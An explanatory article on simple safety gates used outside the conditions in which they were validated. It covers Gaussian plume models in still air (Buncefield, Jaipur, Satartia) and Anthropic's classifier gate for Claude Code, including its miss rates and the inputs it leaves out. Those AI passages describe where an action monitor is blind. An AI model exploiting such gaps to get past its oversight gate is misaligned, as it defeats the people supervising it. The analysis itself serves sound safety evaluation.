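# When simple safety models are used outside their valid conditions: hazard dispersion models and gates on AI behaviour

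## How a simple model becomes a safety gate

A gate is a check that allows, holds or blocks an action. Engineers and regulators use gates for actions that could hurt people, such as a factory's discharge of gas or a rocket launch, and in recent years AI companies have used them to check commands that an AI system is about to run. Many gates rely on a simple model, which may be a formula, a rule, a lookup table or a small classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories). Such a model uses few inputs and ignores most of the situation, but it can be accurate in the conditions in which people have tested it. If conditions move outside that range and the gate keeps using the model as before, it may allow dangerous actions or block safe ones.

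The walk-through metal detector at an airport is a gate that measures one thing, the disturbance of a magnetic field. Staff search passengers whose reading exceeds a threshold and let the rest through. The detector's valid regime, the range of conditions in which evidence supports its stated accuracy, covers metal objects above a certain size. If a harmless belt buckle sets it off, that is a false alarm, or false positive. If a small steel knife stays under the threshold, that is a missed hazard, or false negative. A ceramic knife also gets through, with the detector as silent as it is for empty pockets, but in this case the detector is out of regime. No threshold setting would catch the knife, and the detector's record on steel knives is not evidence of how it performs on ceramic ones.

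AI developers use simple gates mostly because they are fast and need little computation. An AI agent, which carries out a task by running commands and editing files, can take many actions in one session, and few people will put up with a check that slows every one. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Most of the approved actions may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove inattention. The automatic gate that Anthropic built instead first applies fixed rules, which let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. Riskier actions go to a classifier, which first gives a quick yes-or-no answer,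 then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Developers also use simple gates because they are easy to inspect, and a user can print and read the default rules of this one. The classifier runs on a full-sized language model and is simple only in its input, which includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text, need even less computation.

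A safety gate that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more hazards, as Anthropic found when it measured both. On its own, the quick filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones taken from real sessions. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed hazards to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 recorded cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to about 30%. The gate became the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

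### The Gaussian plume

Simple models have been used this way for gas clouds for much longer. A dispersion model predicts where a released gas or aerosol goes and how concentrated it is there. The standard simple model, the Gaussian plume, rests on work from the 1930s to the 1960s, and Hanna, Briggs and Hosker (1982), in *Handbook on Atmospheric Diffusion*, still called it the basic workhorse for such calculations. It describes a continuous release in a steady wind. The gas drifts straight downwind and spreads as it goes, and its concentration across the plume follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, highest in the middle and falling towards the edges.

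For a leak at ground level, the concentration on the ground directly downwind is

C = Q / (π u σy σz)

which is the form that Turner (1970), in *Workbook of Atmospheric Dispersion Estimates*, gave to a generation of air pollution engineers. The symbols mean the following:

- C is the concentration, in grams per cubic metre, averaged over about ten minutes.
- Q is the release rate, in grams per second.
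- u is the wind speed, in metres per second.
- σy ("sigma y") is the sideways spread of the plume in metres, measured as the standard deviation of the bell curve.
- σz is the vertical spread, measured in the same way.

The formula is easier to follow in two pieces. Q/u is the mass of gas in each metre of plume: a leak of 100 g/s into a wind of 5 m/s puts 20 g into every metre of air that goes by. The product π σy σz acts as the cross-section through which that mass has spread. Divide one by the other and the result is a concentration. (In open air the cross-section would be 2π σy σz. The ground reflects the gas that would otherwise have spread downwards, and this doubles the concentration.)

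Both spreads grow with distance, at a rate that depends on how turbulent the air is. Few sites measure turbulence directly, so in 1961 the meteorologist Frank Pasquill proposed using wind speed and the state of the sky to assign the air a stability class, from A (strong mixing) to F (very little). On a sunny day the ground heats the air above it, the air churns, and a plume dilutes quickly. On a clear night the ground cools, the lowest air becomes the coldest and heaviest, and vertical mixing nearly stops. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, still publishes the lookup table in *Pasquill Stability Classes*. Fitted curves then give σy and σz for each class. The table below uses the open-country coefficients that Gary Briggs published in 1973, at 1 km from a leak of 100 g/s. The wind is 2 m/s in every row, so only the class changes.

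| Class | Typical conditions | σy at 1 km | σz at 1 km | C at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong sun, wind under 2 m/s | 210 m | 200 m | 0.4 mg/m³ |
| B | Strong sun, wind 3–5 m/s | 153 m | 120 m | 0.9 mg/m³ |
| C | Strong sun, wind over 5 m/s | 105 m | 73 m | 2.1 mg/m³ |
| D | Heavy overcast, or a windy night | 76 m | 38 m | 5.5 mg/m³ |
| E | Cloudy night, wind 2–3 m/s | 57 m | 23 m | 12 mg/m³ |
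| F | Clear night, wind 2–3 m/s | 38 m | 12 m | 34 mg/m³ |

From top to bottom the prediction rises about ninetyfold on the strength of one letter.

### The same leak on three nights

Suppose the leak is at an industrial site and the nearest house is 1 km directly downwind. The formula becomes a gate if a site rule allows work to go ahead only when the predicted concentration at the house is below 10 mg/m³ (an invented threshold).

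On an overcast night with a wind of 5 m/s, the stability class is D. Each metre of plume holds 20 g spread over a cross-section of about 9,100 m², so the predicted concentration is 2.2 mg/m³ and the gate allows the work. On a clear night with a wind of 2 m/s, the class is F. Each metre then holds 50 g spread over about 1,500 m², so the predicted concentration is 34 mg/m³, roughly fifteen times higher, and the gate blocks the work.

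The 2.2 is better supported than the 34. Turner listed the cases in which an estimated ground-level concentration on the plume's centreline should be right within a factor of three. The list includes neutral air out to a few kilometres, which covers the 2.2, but stable air only out to a few hundred metres. The 34 falls outside that range, where Turner warned that estimates of the vertical spread could be wrong severalfold.

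If the wind drops to 0.2 m/s on another clear night, the formula gives a concentration of about 340 mg/m³. But at that speed the gas would take 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, to reach the house, while the curves for σy and σz describe averages over about ten minutes in a wind with a definite speed and direction. The formula assumes a steady wind, and air that slow shifts direction and stops over 83 minutes. Turner considered quantitative estimates "nearly impossible" for very light winds on a clear night. The output carries no warning of this, and 340 appears in the same units and format as 2.2.

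Practitioners have long known about the problem. Hanna and colleagues wrote that newcomers often ask what happens when the wind speed u goes to zero, and that the standard reply is that calm means 0.5 m/s. They said this only seems facetious, because air near the ground seldom stops entirely. The Ministry for the Environment's *Good Practice Guide for Atmospheric Dispersion Modelling* (2004), written for New Zealand's regulators and consultants, notes that plume models generally have a lower limit on wind speed, either 0.5 or 1 m/s, and that in some cases they raise slower readings to that limit. The choice of minimum is a programmer's convention, but it changes the result for the same weather. In the example, a minimum of 0.5 m/s lowers the calculated concentration from 340 to 136 mg/m³, and a minimum of 1 m/s lowers it to 68 mg/m³.

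All three figures would block the work, but in a near-calm the gate can also err by allowing it. Suppose a second house is the same distance away but 200 m to one side of the plume's centreline. The full formula includes a factor for sideways distance, exp(−y²/2σy²), where y is the distance from the centreline. In class F at 1 km, this factor is about one in a million for the second house. The predicted concentration there is therefore less than a thousandth of a milligram per cubic metre, and a gate that checked only that house would allow the work. But viewed from the source, the house is only 11 degrees off the centreline. Hanna and colleagues reported that on clear, nearly calm nights, plumes meander so much that the wind direction has a standard deviation of 20 degrees or more. The second house is well inside the area the gas may reach.

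In the versions of the lookup table printed by Turner and by Hanna and colleagues, the night-time cells for wind below 2 m/s are blank, which served as a small warning. Some users filled the gap with an extra class, G. One review of field experiments in G conditions found that the observed spreads matched anything from class A to class F, and Hanna and colleagues concluded that the tabulated method gives no definite answer there. NOAA's version of the table has E and F in the same cells, so a user who looks up a clear night at 0.2 m/s now gets a class and can use it to calculate a number.

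### What a validation pass covers

Modellers test a dispersion model against field trials. A team releases a measured amount of a harmless tracer gas, sets out samplers in arcs downwind, and compares the readings with the model's predictions. Two common scores are the share of predictions that fall between half and twice the measured value, and the mean bias, which shows whether the model predicts too high or too low on average. *Air quality model performance evaluation* (Chang and Hanna, 2004) suggests that a good model should have a mean bias under about 30% and a scatter under about a factor of two. It finds no single best measure and advises using several together.

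An invented example shows why several statistics are better than one, and when none of them help. Suppose a trial covers 100 hours, 95 of them breezy and five nearly calm. The model is exactly right in every breezy hour, but in the calm hours the measured concentration is ten times the prediction. The model then has 95% of its predictions within a factor of two of the measurements, but its average prediction is 31% below the average measurement, just past Chang and Hanna's limit. If the team had measured only on breezy days, both scores would be perfect, and no other statistic computed from those 95 hours could reveal the model's error in calm conditions.

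Real trials have gaps of this kind. The curves behind the stability classes come mainly from Project Prairie Grass, a 1950s campaign over flat, uniform grassland, with releases near the ground and samplers less than 1 km away. Beyond 1 km the published curves continue as dashed lines, which Hanna and colleagues called "a guess". Briggs's coefficients also draw on measurements out to 10 km, but some of these came from a plume released 108 m up, which is a different situation from a leak at ground level. Stable air with little wind has been studied least. In *Revisiting 1992 HARMO1 (Riso) comments on limitations of short range atmospheric dispersion*, Hanna (2013) added this condition to a list of short-range models' weaknesses first drawn up two decades earlier, and noted that the two main tracer experiments on it dated from the 1970s.

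An AI gate's scores depend on the sample in the same way. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and collected the 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The resulting rates describe staff at an AI company using a programming tool, and applying them to an accountant's office, for example, would require separate evidence. Anthropic later reported that the share of actions the gate blocks stays flat however long a session runs. This is some reassurance about session length, but which actions the gate blocks could still change as a session goes on.

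Regulators still rely on the plume formula despite its well-known limits, partly because it performs well with little computing. A desktop computer can process a year of weather in minutes, the inputs come from ordinary weather records, and results are easy to compare between studies. More elaborate models do not always perform better. New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment listed points near the source in winds above 1 m/s among the cases where an advanced model may do no better. Hanna judged that computers had become faster by many orders of magnitude since 1992 while the models had improved by perhaps a factor of two, because the natural variability of the atmosphere swamps the gain. The formula also has official standing. Hanna and colleagues remarked that it had entered most government guidebooks and so acquired a "blessed" status, after which people applied it without asking whether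 it was suitable. The Ministry complained in its guide that consultants had used the country's customary plume model in this way for odour complaints, long distances and hilly country.

### Conditions that break the formula

The same guide says plume models generally apply where the terrain is not steep, the weather is uniform across the area, and calms or light winds are rare. It also says nobody can prescribe the exact conditions in advance, so modellers have to rely on experience for the rest. Environment Canada's *Training on atmospheric dispersion in urban environments* adds two limits: releases that start and stop, and places within 100 m of the source, where nobody had validated the simple models. Each limit has a physical cause that breaks a different assumption of the models.

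Calm removes the steady wind that the formula assumes. An inversion, a layer in which the air grows warmer with height, interferes with the vertical spread. When it lies above the plume, it acts as a lid and traps gas that the formula continues to spread upwards. Turner limited σz to 0.47 times the height of the lid, and treated the gas as evenly mixed beneath the lid from twice the distance at which σz reaches that limit. This works if the height of the lid, or mixing depth, is known. Hanna estimated that the mixing depth is "fuzzy" 30 to 40% of the time or more, and traced large errors in both directions to wrong values of it. When an inversion breaks up, chimney gas that collected overnight in the stable air above the ground can come down all at once as the morning sun sets the lower air churning. Meteorologists call this fumigation. The basic formula cannot reproduce it, because it calculates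 each hour separately and leaves out gas released earlier.

None of the formula's five symbols represents density, so the formula treats the released gas as if it weighed the same as air and moved with it. A dense gas, such as chlorine or the cold vapour of liquefied natural gas, slumps under its own weight, spreads out in a shallow layer (even a short way upwind) and runs downhill. Good models of dense gas existed by 2013, according to Hanna, but the US Environmental Protection Agency did not use them for regulation.

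The formula assumes flat ground and a plume that travels in a straight line, and neither assumption holds on slopes. Valleys channel a plume, hills deflect it, and at night cold air drains downhill regardless of the wind higher up. Experiments in complex terrain generally found σy and σz to be 2 to 10 times what Pasquill's curves predict. Because the formula divides by both, an error of that size in each would make the true concentration on the centreline 4 to 100 times lower than predicted. But a plume that wide also carries gas to places where the formula predicts almost none, so overestimating the centreline concentration provides no margin of safety there.

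Wind shear is a change of wind speed or direction with height. The formula uses one speed and one direction, but in sheared air the top of a plume can travel in a different direction from the bottom, and vertical mixing then spreads the gas across the angle between them. Pasquill's rough correction for long distances adds 0.03(Δα)²x² to σy², where Δα is the turn of the wind over the depth of the plume, in radians, and x is the distance. At 10 km in class D, a turn of 30 degrees increases the sideways spread from about 570 m to about 1,070 m. The correction needs wind measurements at more than one height, which a single weather mast near the ground may not provide.

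The plume formula leaves out the time gas takes to travel. It places the gas along a straight line at once, "like a beam of light" in the New Zealand guide's comparison, using the wind at the source for that hour. This is also why the danger zones drawn by ALOHA, a program for emergency responders, are so smooth and symmetrical. The shortcut does little harm over a few hundred metres, but over longer distances the wind can change while the gas is on its way. A front, the boundary between two masses of air, can shift the wind within minutes. Hanna pointed out that a plume may travel only 5 km in an hour, while US regulatory practice accepted one-hour plume calculations as valid out to 50 km, which would take ten hours of unchanged wind to reach at that speed.

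## Buncefield and other vapour cloud explosions in still air

On the night of 10 December 2005 a storage tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot about 40 km north-west of London. There was no wind, so petrol vapour spread over the ground in every direction. It ignited early the next morning, and the explosion wrecked the depot. The Gaussian plume formula cannot represent such a cloud because it places gas along a line downwind of the source.

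Tank 912 had been receiving unleaded petrol from a pipeline since about seven in the evening, at roughly 550 m³ an hour. *Buncefield*, an account by the Competent Authority, Britain's joint safety and environmental regulator for major hazard sites, traces the overflow to two failed instruments. The level gauge stuck just after 03:00, and none of its three alarms sounded because they all used the stuck reading. A separate switch should have closed the pipeline when the tank was full, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. Both were equipment faults, whereas the modelling failure concerned what would happen once the petrol overflowed.

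The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board calculated that the tank began to overflow at about 05:20 (the Competent Authority reported that it was spilling by 05:37). Petrol ran out of vents in the roof and fell down the outside, where a deflector plate and a stiffening ring broke it into droplets. The lighter components evaporated as they fell. The droplets also dragged air down with them, so the vapour was well mixed with air when it reached the ground. Evaporation chilled the mixture, which was heavier than the surrounding air, and turned some of its moisture into a white mist visible on security cameras.

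At 05:38 a camera showed the mist flowing out of the bund, the walled enclosure meant to hold spilt liquid. By 05:46 the mist was about 2 m deep and leaving the bund on all sides, and by 05:50 it had crossed the site boundary. One camera recorded a worker parking for an early shift and walking away through knee-deep mist. Tanker drivers raised the alarm, and at 06:01 someone pressed the fire button, which started the firewater pump. The pump house was inside the cloud, and the pump probably ignited it.

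Nobody died, but 43 people were injured, according to FABIG's *Hertfordshire Oil Storage Terminal, Hemel-Hempstead, UK, 10 December 2005*, a case summary by an industry group for fire and explosion engineering. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and lasted five days. The damaged or disrupted businesses on the neighbouring industrial estate employed about 16,500 people, but few of them were at work before dawn on a Sunday.

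*Review of Vapor Cloud Explosion Incidents* (Atkinson, Hall and McGillivray, 2016) puts the final cloud at about 500 by 350 m. Burn marks and blast damage suggested that the concentration was nearly uniform across more than 95% of that area, with no dilute fringe. The investigators concluded that almost all the air had mixed in within about 20 m of the tank. From there the vapour flowed outwards under its own weight at about 1 m/s, and stopped where the ground rose by more than about 3 m. The cloud stayed flammable to its edge, unlike a plume in a steady wind, which keeps thinning along its path.

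### Why hazard assessments left the cloud out

Before Buncefield, planners assumed that the worst event at a fuel depot would be a fire in a pool of spilt liquid. The Investigation Board reported that nobody had thought a huge vapour cloud from tank storage credible enough to plan for. According to Atkinson and colleagues, assessors pictured petrol lying in a bund and evaporating into the wind. They did not consider calm weather because they assumed the vapour would stay where it was. This overlooked the cascade of falling petrol, which produces vapour quickly and drives it outwards at 5 to 8 m/s even without wind.

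The usual choice of weather would have hidden the problem anyway. Assessors pick a few categories to represent all weather. Two standard ones are D5 (stability class D with a wind of 5 m/s), which represents ordinary weather, and F2 (class F with 2 m/s), which represents poor mixing. In the 1990s Lines and Deaves found, in *The Sensitivity of QRA Results to the Inclusion of Low Wind Speed*, that British assessments rarely used winds below 2 m/s. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, generally used four categories, with a lowest wind of 2.4 m/s. The reasons they gave were that most models could not handle lower speeds and that data on how often those speeds occurred were poor. Some assessors also argued that calms were rare. Lines and Deaves replied that the available data did not support this, and that even rare calms "may dominate the risk".

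They showed the effect with a chlorine leak of 1 kg/s lasting 20 minutes in class F. In a wind of 2.4 m/s, the calculated chance of a dangerous dose 1,000 m away was zero. When they spread the wind speed evenly between 0.1 and 2.4 m/s, the chance rose to 2.3%, given a leak and a wind equally likely to blow from any direction. The zero came entirely from the choice of weather, but the 2.3% is rough because they had to run a Gaussian plume model at wind speeds for which nobody had properly validated it. Their refinement still sent the gas downwind in a narrow strip, so it would not have produced a cloud like Buncefield's.

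An explosion at a fuel depot in Jaipur, India, provided a direct test in 2009. Petrol sprayed from an open valve for at least 75 minutes, and the vapour reached more than 500 m from the source in some directions before it exploded. The official inquiry knew the wind had been light, so it ran PHAST, a widely used hazard program, at the lowest wind speed the program accepted. Although the inquiry also overestimated the leak rate by a factor of about four, the predicted cloud was much too small, and none of it moved upwind as the real one had. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the program "is simply not suitable" for such weather.

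Opinions differ on whether anyone should have foreseen the Buncefield explosion. In a note to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, the Board's chairman wrote that it had at first accepted the common expert view that the event was unprecedented, until it learned of earlier explosions of large petrol clouds. FABIG lists several, including one after a tank overflow at Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, and argues that a hazard assessment should have anticipated the incident. The Competent Authority maintains that nobody could reasonably have expected such a severe explosion. These positions are compatible, because large petrol clouds had exploded before, but the explosion at Buncefield was more violent than the models of the time predicted. One method then in use predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks where the cloud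 lay, but the damage indicated more than 2,000. Experts still disagree about the mechanism.

### Twenty-four major incidents

HSE and the US pipeline safety regulator (PHMSA) commissioned Atkinson and colleagues to study how vapour clouds form and explode, mainly to judge the danger at plants that export liquefied natural gas. They examined 24 major vapour cloud incidents. In 12, weather records or well-documented spread of vapour in all directions gave clear evidence of little or no wind. Another five probably happened in the same conditions, and seven happened in light or moderate winds. Atkinson (2017), in *Buncefield*, later wrote that more than 70% of such incidents occur in nil wind, a figure that counts the five probable cases as certain.

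The kind of leak differed between the two kinds of weather, as six of the incidents show. The last column is the product of the first two numbers.

| Incident | Wind | Vapour produced per second | Time before ignition | Vapour in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buncefield, UK, 2005 | Nil/low | 19 kg | 23 minutes | 26 tonnes |
| Jaipur, India, 2009 | Nil/low | 34 kg | 75 minutes | 150 tonnes |
| Amuay, Venezuela, 2012 | Nil/low | 67 kg | 68 minutes | 270 tonnes |
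| Flixborough, UK, 1974 | Light or moderate | 670 kg | 45 seconds | 30 tonnes |
| Norco, Louisiana, 1988 | Light or moderate | 257 kg | 30 seconds | 8 tonnes |
| Pasadena, Texas, 1989 | Light or moderate | 643 kg | 60 seconds | 39 tonnes |

The leak at Buncefield took 23 minutes to produce about as much vapour as the chemical works at Flixborough released in 45 seconds. In a wind, only a release as rapid as Flixborough's builds a large cloud, because the wind carries away vapour from a slower leak as fast as it escapes. A slow leak is enough to build a large cloud in still air, and slow leaks are far more common than ruptures.

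This also explains why depot operators had felt safe. Atkinson recalls that after Buncefield, many people in the fuel industry said that overfilling a tank was not uncommon and had never led to anything like this. Nearly all of those earlier overfills happened in windy conditions, when the vapour stays near the tank and disperses without igniting.

Some of the incidents are harder to sort by wind than the counts suggest. At Port Hudson, Missouri, in 1970, the wind was about 2.5 m/s, but the propane settled in a valley where the air was probably still, so the review counts it as a probable still-air case. The review puts two Texas pipeline leaks, at Devers and Lively, in the windy group, with winds of about 2 m/s. But both clouds first ignited only after several minutes, and both spread further across the wind than along it, as gravity-driven clouds can. Where investigators inferred still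 air from the shape of a heavy cloud, they could also have mistaken a light breeze for still air.

### A propane leak in three kinds of weather

Atkinson and colleagues calculated how still air affects a leak from a tank holding 30,000 gallons of propane, through a hole two or four inches wide. In D5 and F2 the flammable cloud soon stops growing, because the wind dilutes propane at its edges as fast as the leak supplies it. The cloud reaches its full extent in under 30 seconds in the review's summary, which uses PHAST, and in under 100 seconds in a later chapter, which uses HSE's program DRIFT. In nil/low wind the cloud keeps growing until the tank is empty, which takes 350 to 1,500 seconds depending on the size of the hole.

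These are the flammable areas for the two-inch hole, converted from acres:

| Weather | Jet pointing downwind | Jet pointing upwards |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | 0.3 hectares | None |
| F2 | 1.0 hectare | 0.06 hectares |
| Nil/low wind | 61 hectares | 61 hectares |

The still-air cloud is 60 times as large as the F2 cloud for the downwind jet and about 1,000 times as large for the upward jet. The review gives the typical difference as a factor of several hundred. If ignition sources are sparse and evenly spread, the cloud's chance of reaching one is roughly proportional to its area.

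The 61 hectares is close to the largest area that this tank's propane could cover and still burn. The review assumed a cloud 2 m deep, which gives a volume of 1.2 million m³. Propane needs a concentration of at least 42 g/m³ to burn, so a cloud of that volume would need at least 51 tonnes to be flammable throughout. The leak releases 32 kg/s, which empties the tank of 48 tonnes in 1,500 seconds. A cloud twice as concentrated would cover half the area, which is still 30 times the F2 result for the downwind jet.

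### The risk in rare hours

Atkinson and colleagues estimate that nil/low wind occurs around 5% of the time at most temperate latitudes. If 5% of hours contain 12 of the 24 incidents, the rate per hour in still air is

(12 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (12 ÷ 0.95) = 19

times the rate in all other hours. Counting the five probable cases as well gives (17 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (7 ÷ 0.95), or about 46 times.

The 5% is the least certain number in this calculation. *Vapor Cloud Explosion at Nil Wind* (Gavelli, Wilson and Hendrickson, 2022), a follow-up study for PHMSA, found winds below 1 m/s about 20% of the time in US weather records. Of the 24 incidents, 14 happened in the mainland United States. Using 20% instead of 5% lowers the ratios to about 4 and 10. Gavelli and colleagues think their figure is probably too high because of how weather stations measure and report winds below 1.5 m/s, so the true ratios may lie between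 the two sets of results.

The choice of incidents also affects the ratio. The reviewers looked for the most significant explosions and those with usable records, so the ratio describes severe, well-documented incidents. It doesn't measure how often leaks occur, and there is no obvious reason why a tank should overflow more often on a calm night. Eight of the cases came from a set of US pipeline accidents selected because ignition was delayed and a vapour cloud had time to form, which favours still air. Six of those eight burned as flash fires without exploding. Excluding the six changes little. That leaves 8 clear cases, 5 probable and 5 windy, and if still air occurs in 5% of hours, the ratios become 15 and 49. Darkness may account for part of the excess. Gavelli and colleagues point out that most of the accidents happened at night, when fewer people are around to notice a leak.

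Even at the lowest of these ratios, a gate's average accuracy can mislead. If still air makes up 5% of hours, a gate that fails only in still air is right 95% of the time but misses at least half of the 24 incidents. An AI gate could fail in the same way if dangerous actions clustered in a few unusual kinds of session, which is a reason to test rare conditions separately.

### What counts as still air

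The review defines nil/low wind as wind so weak near the ground that it carries away only a small proportion of the vapour accumulating around the source, so whether a given night qualifies depends partly on the cloud. Atkinson and colleagues quantify this definition in two ways.

The first concerns the air before any leak. The Richardson number compares the weight of the cold layer near the ground on a clear night, which resists mixing, with the stirring effect of the wind above it:

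Ri = g h (Δρ/ρ₀) / u²

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the depth of the cold layer, Δρ/ρ₀ is the fractional difference in density across it, and u is the speed of the wind above. Turbulence collapses when Ri exceeds about 0.25. For a typical layer 30 m deep with a density difference of 1%, this means a wind above slower than 3.4 m/s. By the review's rule of thumb, the wind at ground level stops completely if the overlying wind is 3 m/s or less when the ground is cooling rapidly. An instrument high enough to sit in the overlying wind could record a gentle breeze while the air around a leaking tank is still.

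The second calculation concerns the cloud itself, which is also heavy and also resists mixing. Experiments by Gary Briggs and colleagues on heavy gas lying in hollows showed that a light wind strips gas only near the upwind edge, at a rate of

V = 0.05 U³ / g′

cubic metres per second for each metre of the cloud's width. U is the wind speed over the cloud, and g′ is gravity multiplied by the fraction by which the cloud is denser than air, typically 0.5 to 1 m/s². Because U is cubed, halving the wind cuts the loss to an eighth. For a cloud 400 m wide, about the size of Buncefield's, with g′ at 0.75, a wind of 1 m/s removes about 27 m³ of vapour and air per second, and a wind of 2 m/s removes about 213 m³. By the review's estimate, the overflowing tank was supplying 198 m³ per second. At 1 m/s most of that would have stayed in the cloud, and at 2 m/s the wind would have kept pace with the supply.

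The review uses the same formula to derive a wind limit. Three-quarters of a typical cloud stays undiluted only if the wind at the standard measuring height of 10 m is below about 1.35 to 1.95 m/s. F2, the category assessors use for bad weather, is just above that range, so it does not cover the winds in which clouds begin to behave differently. Gavelli and colleagues set their limit at 1 m/s because that is the lowest wind speed the fast hazard programs can handle. Between 1 m/s and the review's limit, these programs run normally but may describe the wrong kind of cloud.

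### A method for still air

For still air, the review recommends a different simple model, which Atkinson and a colleague had published through FABIG in 2013. It multiplies the estimated volume of vapour and air mixture produced each second by the duration of the leak, then divides by an assumed depth to get the cloud's area. For Buncefield, 198 m³ per second for 1,400 seconds gives about 277,000 m³, which at a depth of 2 m would fill a circle with a radius of 210 m. The real cloud was not circular, but its average radius was about 212 m.

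The review calls this close agreement fortuitous because the depth was an arbitrary choice, although the method had not been tuned to Buncefield. For Jaipur, the method gives 499 m, against about 460 m observed to the south and east. This is weaker support because the reviewers also had to assume how rich the cloud was. Still, the method came much closer than PHAST had, and it needs no special software.

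The method suits only fairly level sites, and it gives the volume of a cloud but not its shape. HSE's *Buncefield investigation* simulated the spread in detail and found that terrain and obstacles strongly affect a cloud in zero wind. Mixing close to a high-pressure jet is also poorly understood, so the starting concentration for a leak of pressurised propane is uncertain.

### What guidance requires

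The US rule for siting liquefied natural gas plants, as Gavelli and colleagues quoted it in June 2022, did not require developers to model still air. Developers had to use weather that gives longer predicted distances than other conditions at the site "at least 90 percent of the time". They could therefore ignore the worst 10% of hours, which could include every hour of a weather condition that occurs 5% of the time. Alternatively, they could use class F with a wind of 2.01 m/s (F2). Most studies used 1 or 2 m/s. PHMSA commissioned the follow-up study to help it decide whether to change the rule.

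Atkinson reported in 2017 that in Britain, HSE now bases its planning zones around petrol terminals on Buncefield-type incidents alone, because they dominate the risk there. Many petrol depots had also added gravity-driven clouds to their safety assessments, but awareness of these clouds was still uncommon at sites handling liquefied petroleum gas, which has a similar history of still-air incidents. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids refers assessors elsewhere for "the special case of petrol" and says that a position on petrol and similar substances is still being developed. In a presentation on its dispersion work, HSE (2019) listed the spread of dense gas in low or zero wind among the gaps in current knowledge.

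Gas detectors could make up for some of this uncertainty. In still air the vapour spreads in all directions over many minutes, so a few sensors can detect it in time to stop the leak. In a wind, the plume can pass between sensors, and the cloud reaches full size before a shutdown can help. Buncefield had no gas detectors, and the Investigation Board recommended vapour detection for fuel depots. According to Atkinson, however, the joint industry and government group that put the Board's recommendations into practice did not support this one.

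## The Satartia pipeline rupture and the buffer zone that left out the town

In February 2020 a carbon dioxide pipeline broke on a hillside about a mile from Satartia, a Mississippi town of around 50 people. As at Buncefield, the gas was heavier than air and there was too little wind to disperse it. But here the ground sloped, so the gas flowed down into the town. Nine years earlier the pipeline's operator, Denbury Gulf Coast Pipelines, had paid for a calculation of how far away a release could cause harm, and Satartia lay beyond that distance.

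### What the radius decided

US rules require pipeline operators to identify the stretches of pipe that "could affect" a high consequence area. According to Summit Carbon Solutions' *Dispersion Analysis* (2024), a filing for a planned carbon dioxide pipeline in South Dakota, the definition covers cities, smaller towns and villages, navigable waterways and environmentally sensitive places. A stretch outside such an area still counts if a release could reach the area, for instance as a drifting cloud. Operators must do more on the identified stretches to make a release less likely and less harmful.

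The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, investigated the rupture. According to its *Failure Investigation Report* (2022), Denbury hired an outside company in 2011 to produce an "affected radius model", and used the model to draw a buffer zone on both sides of the pipeline. Denbury relied on this zone to identify which stretches could affect a high consequence area and to plan its public awareness programme. Satartia was outside the zone, so the programme and local emergency response plans left the town out. Denbury had held no drills with local responders because its modelling had not shown that a rupture would affect Satartia.

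The zone was a gate because it let the pipeline run past a town without these precautions. It was set once, unlike a gate that checks each job separately, and Anthropic's fixed rule on editing project files works in a similar way to the zone. An error in a boundary like this can last for years because nobody rechecks the cases it lets through.

### The night of 22 February 2020

In January and February, the four nearest cities with records each got 17 to 23 inches of rain, at least 7 inches more than usual. The wet hillside slid and pulled on the pipe until a weld broke at 7:06 p.m. Laboratory tests found no defect in the pipe or the weld that could have contributed to the break. Denbury eventually reported a release of 31,405 barrels, or about 5,000 m³ of liquid. PHMSA thinks the true amount was probably higher because of an error in operating a valve. The control room received confirmation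 at 7:15 that the valves on either side of the break had closed, but one did not close completely until 10:25.

Carbon dioxide is about one and a half times as heavy as air. The escaping gas dug a crater about 40 feet deep on one side. At first the gas moved down the slope to the east, away from the town, and stayed in the bowl of the crater. But more kept escaping, with no significant wind to disperse it, and the gas rose over the crest of the hill and flowed west into the Yazoo River valley, where Satartia lies.

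The first call to the county's emergency dispatcher, at 7:15, described a foul smell and a green fog across the highway. Responders suspected chlorine and began contacting the local water utility. Two minutes later someone reported a person who might be having a seizure. At about 7:30 another caller described a loud roar. A responder said it sounded as if a gas line had erupted, and the responders turned their attention to carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. Denbury had not warned them, and they contacted the company themselves about 40 minutes after the rupture.

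The authorities evacuated or turned back about 200 people, including everyone in Satartia. Forty-five people sought hospital care, and nobody died. The gas overcame people in a vehicle near the highway, and rescuers had to bring them out. Other drivers had engine trouble. A woman in the house nearest the rupture passed out when she went to look at the cloud, but she regained consciousness and escaped with her partner.

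US safety authorities treat a carbon dioxide concentration of 40,000 parts per million (4%) as immediately dangerous to life and health. Air monitoring began only at 10:30 p.m., more than three hours after the rupture, so there are no measurements of what people in the town breathed when the cloud arrived. By the time responders checked inside buildings, outdoor levels had fallen below 5,000 parts per million, but they still found up to 28,000 indoors.

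### The fixed zone and the live forecast

At 7:30, 24 minutes after the rupture, responders opened a plume forecast from the National Weather Service. The forecast, based on the local weather and the type of gas, showed the carbon dioxide moving directly towards Satartia. By PHMSA's account, responders then called for the town's evacuation. According to Denbury's accident form, the evacuation began at about 7:20. If the form is right, the forecast confirmed a decision that local officials had already made.

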